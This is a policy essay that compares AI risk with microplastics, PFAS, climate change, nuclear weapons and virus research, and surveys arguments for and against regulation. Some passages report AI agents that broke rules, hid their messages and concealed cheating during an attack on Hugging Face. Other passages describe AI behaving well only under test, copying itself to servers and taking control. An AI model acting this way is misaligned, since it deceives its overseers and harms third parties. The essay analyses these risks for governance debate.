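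In the brain study, half a gram of brain left about 41 milligrams of residue after the bath, while half a gram of liver or kidney left about 3 milligrams. The reported plastic equaled 6% to 7% of the residue in all three organs. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the instrument were responding to undigested tissue, though it could also be a coincidence.

Another of the critics' arguments is weaker. Monikh and colleagues calculate that the reported weight implies more than a quadrillion flakes of plastic in each gram of brain, and doubt that the tissue has room for them. But by their own measurements, the flakes are so small that together they would fill less than 1% of the tissue's volume. Nihart and colleagues also have an answer to the charge of contamination. The 2016 samples had spent seven or eight years in storage and the 2024 samples only a few months, yet the newer ones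 contained more plastic. The critique that Nature Medicine published, *Challenges in studying microplastics in human brain*, was milder than the manuscript and said that the shortcomings "may affect the reliability" of the amounts. Campen, West and colleagues (2025) published a reply in the same journal that December. Matthew Campen, who led the brain research, told reporters that his critics had produced no data showing that the findings were wrong.

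In January 2026 a Guardian investigation into the dispute, republished by Mother Jones (2026), identified seven studies that other researchers had challenged in journals. One scientist had serious doubts about more than half of the most prominent papers on microplastics in tissue. Nobody alleged misconduct. Fortune (2026) added that Rauert's research listed 18 studies that had not allowed for fat being mistaken for plastic.

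Better measurements have since produced lower figures. In April 2026 Runting Li and colleagues reported in Nature Health on 191 brain samples from China, tested by more than one method. Healthy tissue averaged 50 micrograms per gram. Sassmannshausen and Samantaroy (2026), in *Microplastics*, point out that this is almost a hundred times less than in the New Mexico study. Every healthy sample contained microplastics. One outside expert called these figures much more dependable than earlier ones, while another thought it highly unlikely that the particles came from the tissue.

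More than 30 scientists have asked for standards like those of a forensic laboratory for detecting microplastics in the body, with at least two strong, independent tests on the same sample where possible. Leon Barron, one of the group's leaders, said that finding something in the body is a long way from proving that it is plastic, and further still from proving that it does harm, according to Imperial College London's *Experts urge caution over microplastics in tissue claims*. Susanne Brander of the Pew Charitable Trusts was surer that the plastic is there, telling National Geographic that it is definitely present in human tissue but that its effects there are unknown.

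Researchers are also getting closer to a mechanism for harm. Chemists at Columbia University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that the surface of plastic fragments in water produces reactive molecules of a kind that damages cells, according to International Business Times' *Microplastics May Harm the Body by Turning Water Into Damaging Molecules*. A mechanism makes harm more plausible, but researchers would still need to learn how much plastic it takes to make someone ill. In September 2026 Dušan Materić, a critic of the brain study, was still complaining in The Transmitter's *Measuring plastic in the brain* (2026) of papers without "sufficient quality control". In November 2026 the researchers in IO+'s *Microplastics in the body could one day show up on MRI scans* (2026) called the effect on health "unclear".

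### What governments restricted first

The US Congress banned plastic beads from toothpaste, face scrubs and other rinse-off cosmetics in the Microbead-Free Waters Act of 2015. Legislators were worried about lakes and rivers, where the beads ended up because treatment plants could not catch them all. The bill passed without a recorded vote in either chamber. Several large manufacturers had already promised to stop using the beads, and salt or ground fruit stones worked just as well.

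Britain passed a similar ban in 2017. It covers less than 5% of the microplastics in the British environment, according to the University of Portsmouth's *New policy brief says UK risks irreversible environmental, economic and health harm* (2025). Tyres, textiles and the other main sources are much harder to do without. The brief recommends a national strategy that also covers those sources, arguing that the government shouldn't delay just because the evidence is still emerging.

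The European Union went further in September 2023, when it restricted microplastics that manufacturers add on purpose to products such as cosmetics, detergents, glitter, toys and fertilisers. The restriction also covers the rubber granules on artificial sports pitches, which are the largest source of microplastics added on purpose. The European Chemicals Agency reasoned that the particles persist for a very long time and that nobody can name a safe level, so it treated every release as a risk to be kept down, much as it treats the most persistent toxic chemicals. It did not base its case on proof that the particles make people ill. It estimated that the restriction would prevent about 500,000 tonnes of releases over twenty years at a cost of up to €19 billion, or at most €38 per kilogram prevented.

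The cost is substantial, and the EU spread it over time according to how hard each use is to replace. The ban on microbeads and loose glitter took effect almost at once. Owners of sports pitches have until 2031 to find another filling, and makers of lipstick and nail varnish have until 2035 to replace the microplastics in their products. The restriction does not cover particles that wear off tyres and clothes.

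A worldwide agreement has been much harder to reach. In 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. Talks in Busan that December and in Geneva in August 2025 ended without an agreed text, largely because oil and plastics producers would not accept limits on plastic production. In April 2026 Sassmannshausen and Samantaroy described progress as slow and named the United States among the opponents of such limits.

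The same month, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed adding microplastics to a list of substances in drinking water that it may regulate, and the health department announced $144 million for research into measuring and removing them. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, justified the effort by saying that every brain contains a spoonful of plastic. Funding measurement was a sensible response to what scientists knew, but Kennedy's figure was probably far too high. Monikh and colleagues had warned that a claim like this could damage trust in regulators if it later proved wrong. Lynch, in *When it comes to microplastics and human health*, adds that exaggeration gives vested interests a way to dismiss real environmental dangers.

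### Which parts of AI nobody can recall

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them, as with a lasting pollutant. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them publicly, and copies remained available despite Meta's takedown requests.

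Even so, model weights differ from plastic in that a file does nothing until somebody runs it, and models go out of date. Few people now use the first LLaMA, whereas a plastic bag from 1975 may still be shedding particles. The comparison is closest for a model that can help someone cause a specific, severe harm, such as making a pathogen, because it would remain dangerous long after better models had replaced it for everything else.

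Software can also spread without anyone choosing to install it. In a conversation that Lawfare published, Zittrain recalls the Morris worm of 1988, a program that soon spread to machines everywhere after its creator released it on the early internet. Administrators cleaned up most of it within days because they could take the program apart and disconnect the infected computers, but neither remedy is available for microplastics in a river.

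Most people, however, use AI that runs on the developer's own computers, and the developer can change or withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and reversed it within days. PFAS makers could not take back the chemicals they had released. Withdrawing a whole model proved harder than reversing an update. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, then little more than a year old, from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many customers protested that it soon restored the model for paying subscribers.

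OpenAI could have ignored those customers if it had thought the model was dangerous. A tax office that has dismissed the staff who used to check returns by hand is in a different position, and Doctorow's version of asbestos fits it better than Zittrain's. An engineer could turn off the software in minutes, but the arrangement around it becomes hard to remove. But unlike a family drinking from a contaminated well, an organisation chooses how much to depend on the software, and it can keep some people in practice at the work.

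### What the manufacturers knew

Companies that made these pollutants concealed some of what they knew about them. In 1935 the president of an American asbestos company wrote to another company's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". DuPont kept quiet about PFAS even after American law began to require chemical makers to report evidence of substantial risk. In 2005 it agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle charges, including that it had withheld evidence from 1981 that one of the chemicals passes from a pregnant woman to her fetus. NPR and the television programme Frontline reported in 2020 that the plastics industry had promoted recycling for decades, although a speaker at an industry event in 1974 had expressed "serious doubt" that it could ever pay.

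Fossil fuel companies are a more complicated case. In a 2023 paper in Science, Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found that most of the global warming forecasts Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. Exxon did not keep all of this research secret, since its scientists published many papers in academic journals. But its newspaper advertisements, which far more people read, stressed how uncertain the science was. Much of Exxon's deception lay in telling the public something different from what its own experts believed.

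The heads of several AI companies have publicly warned about the dangers of their own technology, which no asbestos executive did. In May 2023 Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments therefore can't claim that the industry hid the general danger from them, as they could with PFAS. This weakens any argument for regulation that depends on AI companies hiding dangers as DuPont did, but it also gives governments less excuse for waiting.

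But general warnings do a company little harm, and may even help it by making its product sound powerful. DuPont hid specific information, namely test results on a chemical it was selling. AI companies also hold specific information, about what their models did in testing and what has gone wrong inside their own systems. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that the companies had only weak obligations to share it. An executive who speaks frankly about extinction may still prefer not to publish an embarrassing test result. Candour also doesn't remove the externality, because outsiders share the danger whether or not the company is open about it.

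The remedy is a duty to report, with protection for employees who reveal what their company leaves out. In 2025, California adopted similar rules for the largest AI developers. Such a duty must also be enforced, because DuPont was under one for years and still failed to report.

### Urgency or cheap precaution

Microplastics are an awkward precedent for anyone who wants governments to act quickly on AI risk. Waiting has certainly made the pollution worse, but nobody yet knows whether it has made people ill. If the harm turns out to be small, opponents of AI regulation will have a new example of an alarm raised before there was enough evidence. Harvard Health's *Microplastics* describes the findings on heart disease as preliminary but still a cause for concern, which the evidence supports. That level of concern justified banning plastic beads from face scrubs but would not have justified a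 ban on all plastic.

The argument for urgency has to come from PFAS and asbestos, where early restrictions would have saved lives. An advocate who uses these cases must explain why AI is more like asbestos than saccharin, and AI's rapid spread is not enough to show this.

The microplastics case does support precaution where it requires little sacrifice, particularly when it keeps a choice open. A developer could offer a new model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights, so that it can still withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait, but the developer could still publish them at any time, whereas it could not take them back once they were published. A hospital that adopts AI could likewise keep enough staff who can do the work without it.

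Precautions that require little sacrifice may not reach the AI systems that worry people most. Companies and governments would find the most capable models hardest to give up, which makes those models more like tyres than microbeads. The EU's Euro 7 vehicle rules, adopted in 2024, leave tyres on the market but will limit how fast new ones may wear down, starting in 2028. Regulators could write that limit because engineers can weigh a tyre before and after driving. A similar rule for AI would let companies keep selling powerful models as long as some measured hazard stayed below a limit, and it would need a test that developers and regulators both trust.

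## The view that AI is more dangerous than the comparison suggests

Some people who want governments to act quickly think that warming and plastic pollution are too mild to serve as models for AI. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies today's AI. In May 2023, soon after leaving Google, he said that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. He did not want to play down warming, but he said its remedy is easy to name because people need only stop burning carbon. For AI, "it's not at all clear what you should do", he said, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*.

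In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton had little to propose except research. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, reported that Hinton thought a pause in development was unrealistic and wanted companies to keep building AI while putting comparable resources into making it safe. Hinton again contrasted AI with climate change in October 2024, on the night he learned of his Nobel Prize. He told Nobel Prize Outreach, in the interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, that climate policy lacks only political will, but that he had no simple recipe for AI.

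By late 2026, Hinton thought that governments might have only one or two years left to prepare, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He wants an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to which developers would have to show that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he says the alternative is to repeat the mistake of thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, and sue the makers afterwards. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that he has also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

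Hinton puts the chance that AI will eventually take control from humans at 10% to 20%, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects that no research supports such figures. Hinton answers that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which is true but assumes the figure Huang disputes. Hinton's contrast with climate change depends on how fast AI develops, whether it resists control and whether anyone knows how to make it safe, rather than on that figure.

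### Decades of warming and months of AI progress

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported how often its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, finish the work that its researchers give them. In March the agents completed 23% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, and in October they completed an estimated 46%. In the same seven months the world warmed by about 0.02°C, if it kept to the average rate of the past 12 years.

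The agents are uneven, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models. Still, the resources behind them have been growing quickly. In 2024 *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* reported that each year investment in training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these give roughly a tenfold increase every year, compared with about 0.6% a year for the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

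In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) finds that societies eventually governed every upheaval he examines, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, through new norms and institutions. This offers only some reassurance, because we can look back only on upheavals that humanity survived, and governing the printing press took decades. Makrehchi also warns that treaties may be too slow for AI, because models spread more cheaply than nuclear technology.

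He also suggests signs that AI has left the usual pattern. One would be systems that substantially improve their own training without human oversight. OpenAI's agents do not yet do this, since people still assign their tasks, but 46% is much closer than 23%. Another would be change that overwhelms labour markets, schools and courts within months. This has not happened, and it may lag well behind the research, because hospitals and tax offices take years to change how they work.

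The faster AI advances, the less time a government has to learn more before acting, but nobody knows how long the current pace will last. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* therefore recommends rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Governments instead tie climate targets to dates such as 2050.

### A danger that can respond

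Unlike carbon dioxide, an AI system with a goal may respond to a law that restricts it, because it cannot reach the goal if somebody switches it off. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that systems with very different final goals tend to need the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) gives Hinton's version of this idea, which is that a system could come to treat people as an obstacle even if nobody meant it to do harm.

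Such a system might win people's trust, acquire money or copy itself to other servers, according to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. It might also behave well only while people are testing it. Climate scientists do not have this problem, because measuring the ocean's temperature does not change it.

Pollution regulators have faced a similar problem, however, because companies, unlike gases, respond to rules. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official tests and cut nitrogen oxide emissions during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions in ordinary traffic, and AI regulators could likewise check systems in use as well as in tests. But a capable AI system might keep finding new ways to cheat after investigators discovered the first, which Volkswagen's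 software couldn't do. Prosecutors could also charge the people responsible for that software, whereas the threat of prison would not deter an AI system.

### No equivalent of a wind farm

Hinton oversimplifies climate policy when he says that people need only stop burning carbon, because cement and cattle would still produce greenhouse gases. Governments could give an equally simple instruction on AI by telling companies to stop training more powerful models. The real difference is that fossil fuels have substitutes. A wind farm can supply the same electricity as a coal plant without burning carbon, but nobody can yet supply the benefits of highly capable AI in a form that experts agree is safe.

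*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* admitted that technical work may not solve the problem in time, but saw reason for hope because researchers had hardly tried. It estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, and asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. Hinton's own suggestion, which Fortune reported in August 2025, is to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby, but this is a goal without a method for achieving it.

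The lack of a remedy is most serious for loss of control. Governments already have some defences against misuse, such as requiring laboratories to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

It also makes Hinton's version of the FDA harder to run. In a drug trial, thousands of patients take a medicine and doctors record what happens to them. A developer can test a model on millions of questions, but it can't release the model into a thousand separate worlds and count how many end in disaster. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* recommends safety cases instead, which makers of aircraft and medical devices already use. The developer presents a structured argument that its product is safe, with evidence for each claim, and the regulator looks for flaws. That would put the burden of proof on companies, as Hinton wants, but someone still has to find a sound argument that the model is safe.

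### Sudden collapse and slow decline

These differences matter more for some catastrophes than for others. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the risk of one abrupt event that destroys humanity or its prospects. In accumulative risk, smaller harms interact and weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

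Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. By then, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot because they no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society without the earlier problems might have repaired the grids and recovered.

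One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

Kasirzadeh likens accumulative risk to greenhouse gases, and the climate model is reasonable for this kind of risk. In both cases many parties each add a little, the damage lags behind its causes, and governments can tighten the rules as the indicators worsen. But AI has no common unit, like a tonne of carbon dioxide, for adding up each party's contribution, and Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie.

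Climate change is a poor model for a sudden loss of control, because governments that respond late may not get a second chance. Cutting emissions by half still helps, but halving the number of dangerous AI systems may achieve little if a single system is enough to cause the loss of control.

Kasirzadeh would therefore govern the two risks differently. To manage decisive risk, countries would need central control like that over nuclear weapons, with emergency plans and international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risk, they would need many bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could bring down the whole banking system.

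### Losing control without a rebellion

A slow catastrophe can be as severe as a sudden one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through ordinary competition, even if no AI system ever rebels. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps people in charge loses business to firms that put AI in charge.

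The process then spreads beyond the economy. A state that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its voters. Companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can spend the money to influence politicians and the public, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

A gradual loss of human influence to AI would be harder to notice than warming, because GDP could keep rising throughout. It would also weaken people's ability to respond, since they would have little bargaining power once neither employers nor the state needed them. Climate change still leaves voters able to elect a government that cuts emissions. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

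Oil states offer some evidence for this mechanism. Governments that depend on oil revenue often give their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Its case suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they are in place beforehand.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for assuming that AI will advance uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This assumption is open to doubt because AI depends on chip factories and power grids, which a declining society might fail to maintain. The objection is stronger against Kasirzadeh's account of collapse than against gradual disempowerment, in which the economy may keep working very well but no longer benefit people.

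*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that, because there is no single culprit, much of the work has to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people can still meet their needs. The equivalent in climate policy is adaptation, which campaigners neglected for years.

Nuclear winter is a model for catastrophes that fall between sudden and slow. After a nuclear war, soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests in countries that no bomb had hit. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, prefers nuclear winter to nuclear war as a model for AI. It points to disinformation and polarisation as disruptions already spreading through society, and warns against the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. The model captures how one failure leads to another,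 but a nuclear winter only follows a nuclear war, so controlling the weapons is still the surest way to prevent one.

### Nuclear weapons and virus research

Under most climate policies, an airline can keep flying if it pays for its emissions or if somebody else cuts emissions by the same amount. Nobody can offset an escaped virus or a nuclear explosion, so governments restrict who may handle dangerous viruses and nuclear material. People who fear a sudden AI catastrophe want similar restrictions on AI.

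The nuclear model implies inspections, control of essential materials and, for most countries, a ban on having the weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful, and one explanation in Hatz's review is that by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. For AI, some of the works in the review propose controlling advanced chips as governments control enriched uranium. Another proposes that rival powers be able to sabotage each other's AI infrastructure, to deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

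Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that nuclear weapons require special materials, which leave traces that inspectors can detect, whereas AI is mostly software and has countless ordinary uses. They are right about finished models, which anyone can copy. But training a leading model takes a huge data centre full of scarce chips, so governments could restrict the building of new systems more easily than the spread of old ones. Afina and Lewis would rather have something like the FDA oversee the release of AI products. They support Hinton's remedy without sharing his fears, since in 2023 they saw no hard evidence that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

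Hinton now talks about nuclear accidents more than bombs. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* reports that he has likened the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and that he expects a "Chernobyl", such as an enormous blackout, by the end of 2027. He thinks the world could recover and that the shock might make people pay attention. That view is optimistic, given how little some recent climate disasters have changed.

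Gain-of-function research may be closer to the way companies develop AI. Scientists alter a virus to study it, sometimes making it more contagious or deadly. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists create the hazard deliberately, in a few laboratories, and a single accident could release something that copies itself.

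The virus model implies containment and a temporary ban on the riskiest experiments. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, and at the highest level staff may wear sealed suits with their own air supply. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for the most dangerous proposals. Anthropic borrowed the idea of biosafety levels for a policy it published in 2023, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable.

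In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the next year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed on rules for containing the risks. Hinton told Nobel Prize Outreach that this was a good model but would be much harder to apply to AI, which has many more practical uses than the techniques the biologists wanted to control.

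Another obstacle is that private companies pay for the largest AI models. The US government could stop those virus experiments by withholding grants, but it would need legal power over AI companies to have the same effect. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* recommends that governments be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, to halt that development if a model shows worrying abilities, and to require security strong enough to keep out another country's hackers.

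## The view that AI warnings repeat climate alarm

Opponents of AI regulation also compare AI with climate change, but they think governments overreacted to warming. In their account, campaigners and officials exaggerated a danger, the public paid for it, and the same thing is now happening with AI. Some of them say climate change was never real. Others accept that it is real but think people exaggerated it, or that the remedies cost too much. Temperature records can refute the claim that warming is a hoax, but not the objection that preventing it costs too much.

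### Sacks, Trump and the September alarm

David Sacks made his comparison in June 2026, a week after President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before release. He dismissed the evidence for an "imminent catastrophe" and told Fox Business that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so it could lose its lead if it created an "FDA for AI".

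If he meant the FDA literally, the agency's review times support his claim. It aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, which is longer than the lead he described. But such a review delays the release of a finished model, and the company could keep training the next one in the meantime.

Sacks also said that he was open to evidence and that Anthropic's Mythos model was "at the level of a cyber weapon". He accepted one danger that AI companies warn about, but he didn't say what would persuade him of a larger one. The attack on Hugging Face came the next month. When public alarm spread in September, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that it was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026).

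That alarm began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He feared that in six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

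Trump answered on Monday with six posts, according to Gulf News. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the idea of an AI takeover as "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam". He made the comparison most directly in a post quoted by Hindustan Times, writing that those who say AI will destroy the world "are the same people" who said climate change would, and that "now they're on to the next one".

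His other statements were milder. The day before the posts, he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the subject, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. In November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Later that month he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that he opposed "globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News (*US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). Bloomberg reported the word as "robust" instead of "globalist", which would also cover strict domestic laws. With either word, he was describing a danger that needs managing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim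 that it is a hoax.

### Whether the same people gave both warnings

Trump is mostly wrong about who is giving the warnings. The blogger nescio13 (2026) finds in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* that fear of warming and fear of AI are found in "almost completely distinct groups". The September warnings came from people who build AI. Ted Cruz chaired a 2015 Senate hearing that questioned the evidence for man-made warming, but Common Dreams lists him among the senators behind a bill that would let the government block unsafe AI models. Some public figures, including António Guterres and King Charles, have warned about both.

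Even if the same people had given both warnings, that would not make either one false. A warner's record does matter to listeners who cannot check the evidence themselves, and most people cannot check it for AI. But climate scientists have a good record on the basic facts. According to Common Dreams, James Hansen correctly predicted in June 1988 that the year would be the warmest yet measured. The ten warmest years on record have all come since the start of 2015. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 temperature projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with later measurements. Ten matched, and 14 did once the team accounted for actual greenhouse gas emissions. If those scientists were now warning about AI, their record would be a reason to listen.

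Critics who accept that the warming was real but say the predicted catastrophe was exaggerated have a better argument than those who call it a hoax. For years, many studies and news reports treated as "business as usual" a scenario in which coal use rises about fivefold by 2100 and the world warms by more than 4°C. The UN estimates that the policies now in force would lead to a little under 3°C of warming, which would still do great harm. Part of the difference comes from cheap solar power and climate policy, so exaggeration does not explain all of it.

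Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would ruin them. Companies sometimes ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco, and competitors complained that it would protect the company's lead. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* suggests that AI companies have similar motives, because they want excitement before they sell shares to the public and would benefit from a slower pace while money and data centres are short. Its author doubts that AI will end civilisation but still wants regulation, because governments and criminals are already misusing the technology. The companies' motives are a good reason for outsiders to check their claims.

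### The Breakthrough Journal's argument

In November 2026 the Breakthrough Journal published a more careful version of the critics' case. The journal belongs to the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that favours technological solutions to environmental problems. The institute's co-founder Ted Nordhaus made his name with *The Death of Environmentalism*, which he describes in the journal's *The Original Environmental Economist* as a "full-throated attack on ecoapocalypticism". The AI essay has two authors, who say they have spent much of their careers separating the environmental movement's apocalyptic claims from the real risks of climate change and nuclear power. They claim no expertise in AI.

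People who hold this view accept that AI brings real risks and that governments have to deal with them. They have learned from environmental debates to ask how, step by step, a catastrophe would happen, and what assumptions produce the precise-looking numbers attached to it. They say new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, so the necessary measures are less sweeping than either side supposes.

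The essay applies this approach to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents broke rules, hid their messages and covered up their cheating, but the essay finds little sign that they acted of their own volition. OpenAI's training software had rewarded undetected cheating, so the models learned to cheat and to conceal it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured test environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. The essay compares such exercises to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to extremes to learn how it fails. The essay finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) in models that companies have released with reasonable safeguards.

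This is a plausible account of how the agents learned to cheat, but it is hardly reassuring. Safety researchers worry that training can reward behaviour nobody wanted, which can happen whether or not the software is conscious. The comparison with test flights also leaves out the victim, Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. A prototype that crashes into somebody else's house has still caused an accident. Some incidents also happened outside tests. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during internal use as well as in evaluations, though it called the impact minimal.

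The essay also calls misalignment an incoherent idea, because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. The usage can be sloppy, but the first danger is misuse and the second is loss of control, and the two are easy to tell apart.

The paper is more persuasive about extinction, which it treats as the wrong standard for judging AI safety. It cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war as a cause because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although billions might die. But it concluded that an AI could plausibly make enough potent greenhouse gas in secret to overheat the planet. A reasonable objection in the paper is that an AI able to take over so much industry in secret might also be able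 to make more warheads. The paper favors concentrating on plausible catastrophes, especially those in which people use AI as a weapon. This makes some kinds of regulation easier to justify, since a legislator who finds extinction far-fetched may still want to prevent an engineered epidemic.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* gives a precedent for this kind of scrutiny. In 1942 scientists on what became the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose heat faster than the reaction could produce it, and the first bomb test went ahead in 1945. The article argues that people who warn about AI should meet the same standard.

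However, the people building the bomb did the reassuring calculation themselves in 1942, without waiting for those who were worried to prove that the sky would burn. They could also rely on known physics, whereas AI developers have no equations to predict what a more capable model will do. Even physicists got such calculations wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. The fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

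### What AI rules would cost

The economist James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, compared AI rules with climate policy three years before Sacks did. He wrote the report for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington that had opposed the Kyoto Protocol. The copy on the US Justice Department's website is undated, but Gingrich 360's *Newt's World Episode 622* (2023) introduced the report as new that October.

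Broughel bases his case on opportunity cost, which is the value of what people give up when they use money or effort for one purpose instead of another. A rule that holds back a dangerous AI product may also hold back a program that finds new medicines. His example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, a major cause of blindness and death among poor children. By some estimates, European rules on genetically modified crops delayed it by as much as ten years. Regulation was only part of the reason, because breeders also needed years to improve the first version, which contained too little of the nutrient. But the example shows why officials tend to neglect such losses, since the public blames a regulator who approves a harmful product, while people who die waiting for a useful one seldom know that it could have saved them.

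For the most extreme AI risks, Broughel borrows a method from a 1997 book against the Kyoto Protocol. In its last chapter, the institute's founder, Fred Smith, asks whether a danger is real, how bad it is and whether policy can fix it at an acceptable cost. A government can then choose prevention, meaning rules that stop the harm, or resilience, meaning letting society grow rich and adaptable enough to cope. Broughel sets out eight combinations of answers. He judges resilience better in four of them and says either option might be better in the other four. Since prevention is never clearly better, he concludes that resilience should be the default.

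The eight cases don't support that conclusion. Resilience wins four of them, but in two of those there is no danger to prevent, and in the other two no policy can prevent it. Prevention is pointless in all four by definition, and counting them doesn't show how likely they are. In the cases that matter, where the danger is existential and a government can do something about it, wealth is little help, since nobody can recover from extinction. Broughel's one good reply is that a ban might restrain careful developers while criminals and hostile states carried on. That is an argument about how to design the rules, and it applies much more to a ban in one country than to a duty to test models.

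Broughel makes an exception for dangers that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. If software were likely to make it easy for people to create dangerous pathogens, he would consider it reasonable to restrict access by law. This was hypothetical in 2023. By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed that military researchers had tried to use its AI to create bioweapons, according to GZERO Media.

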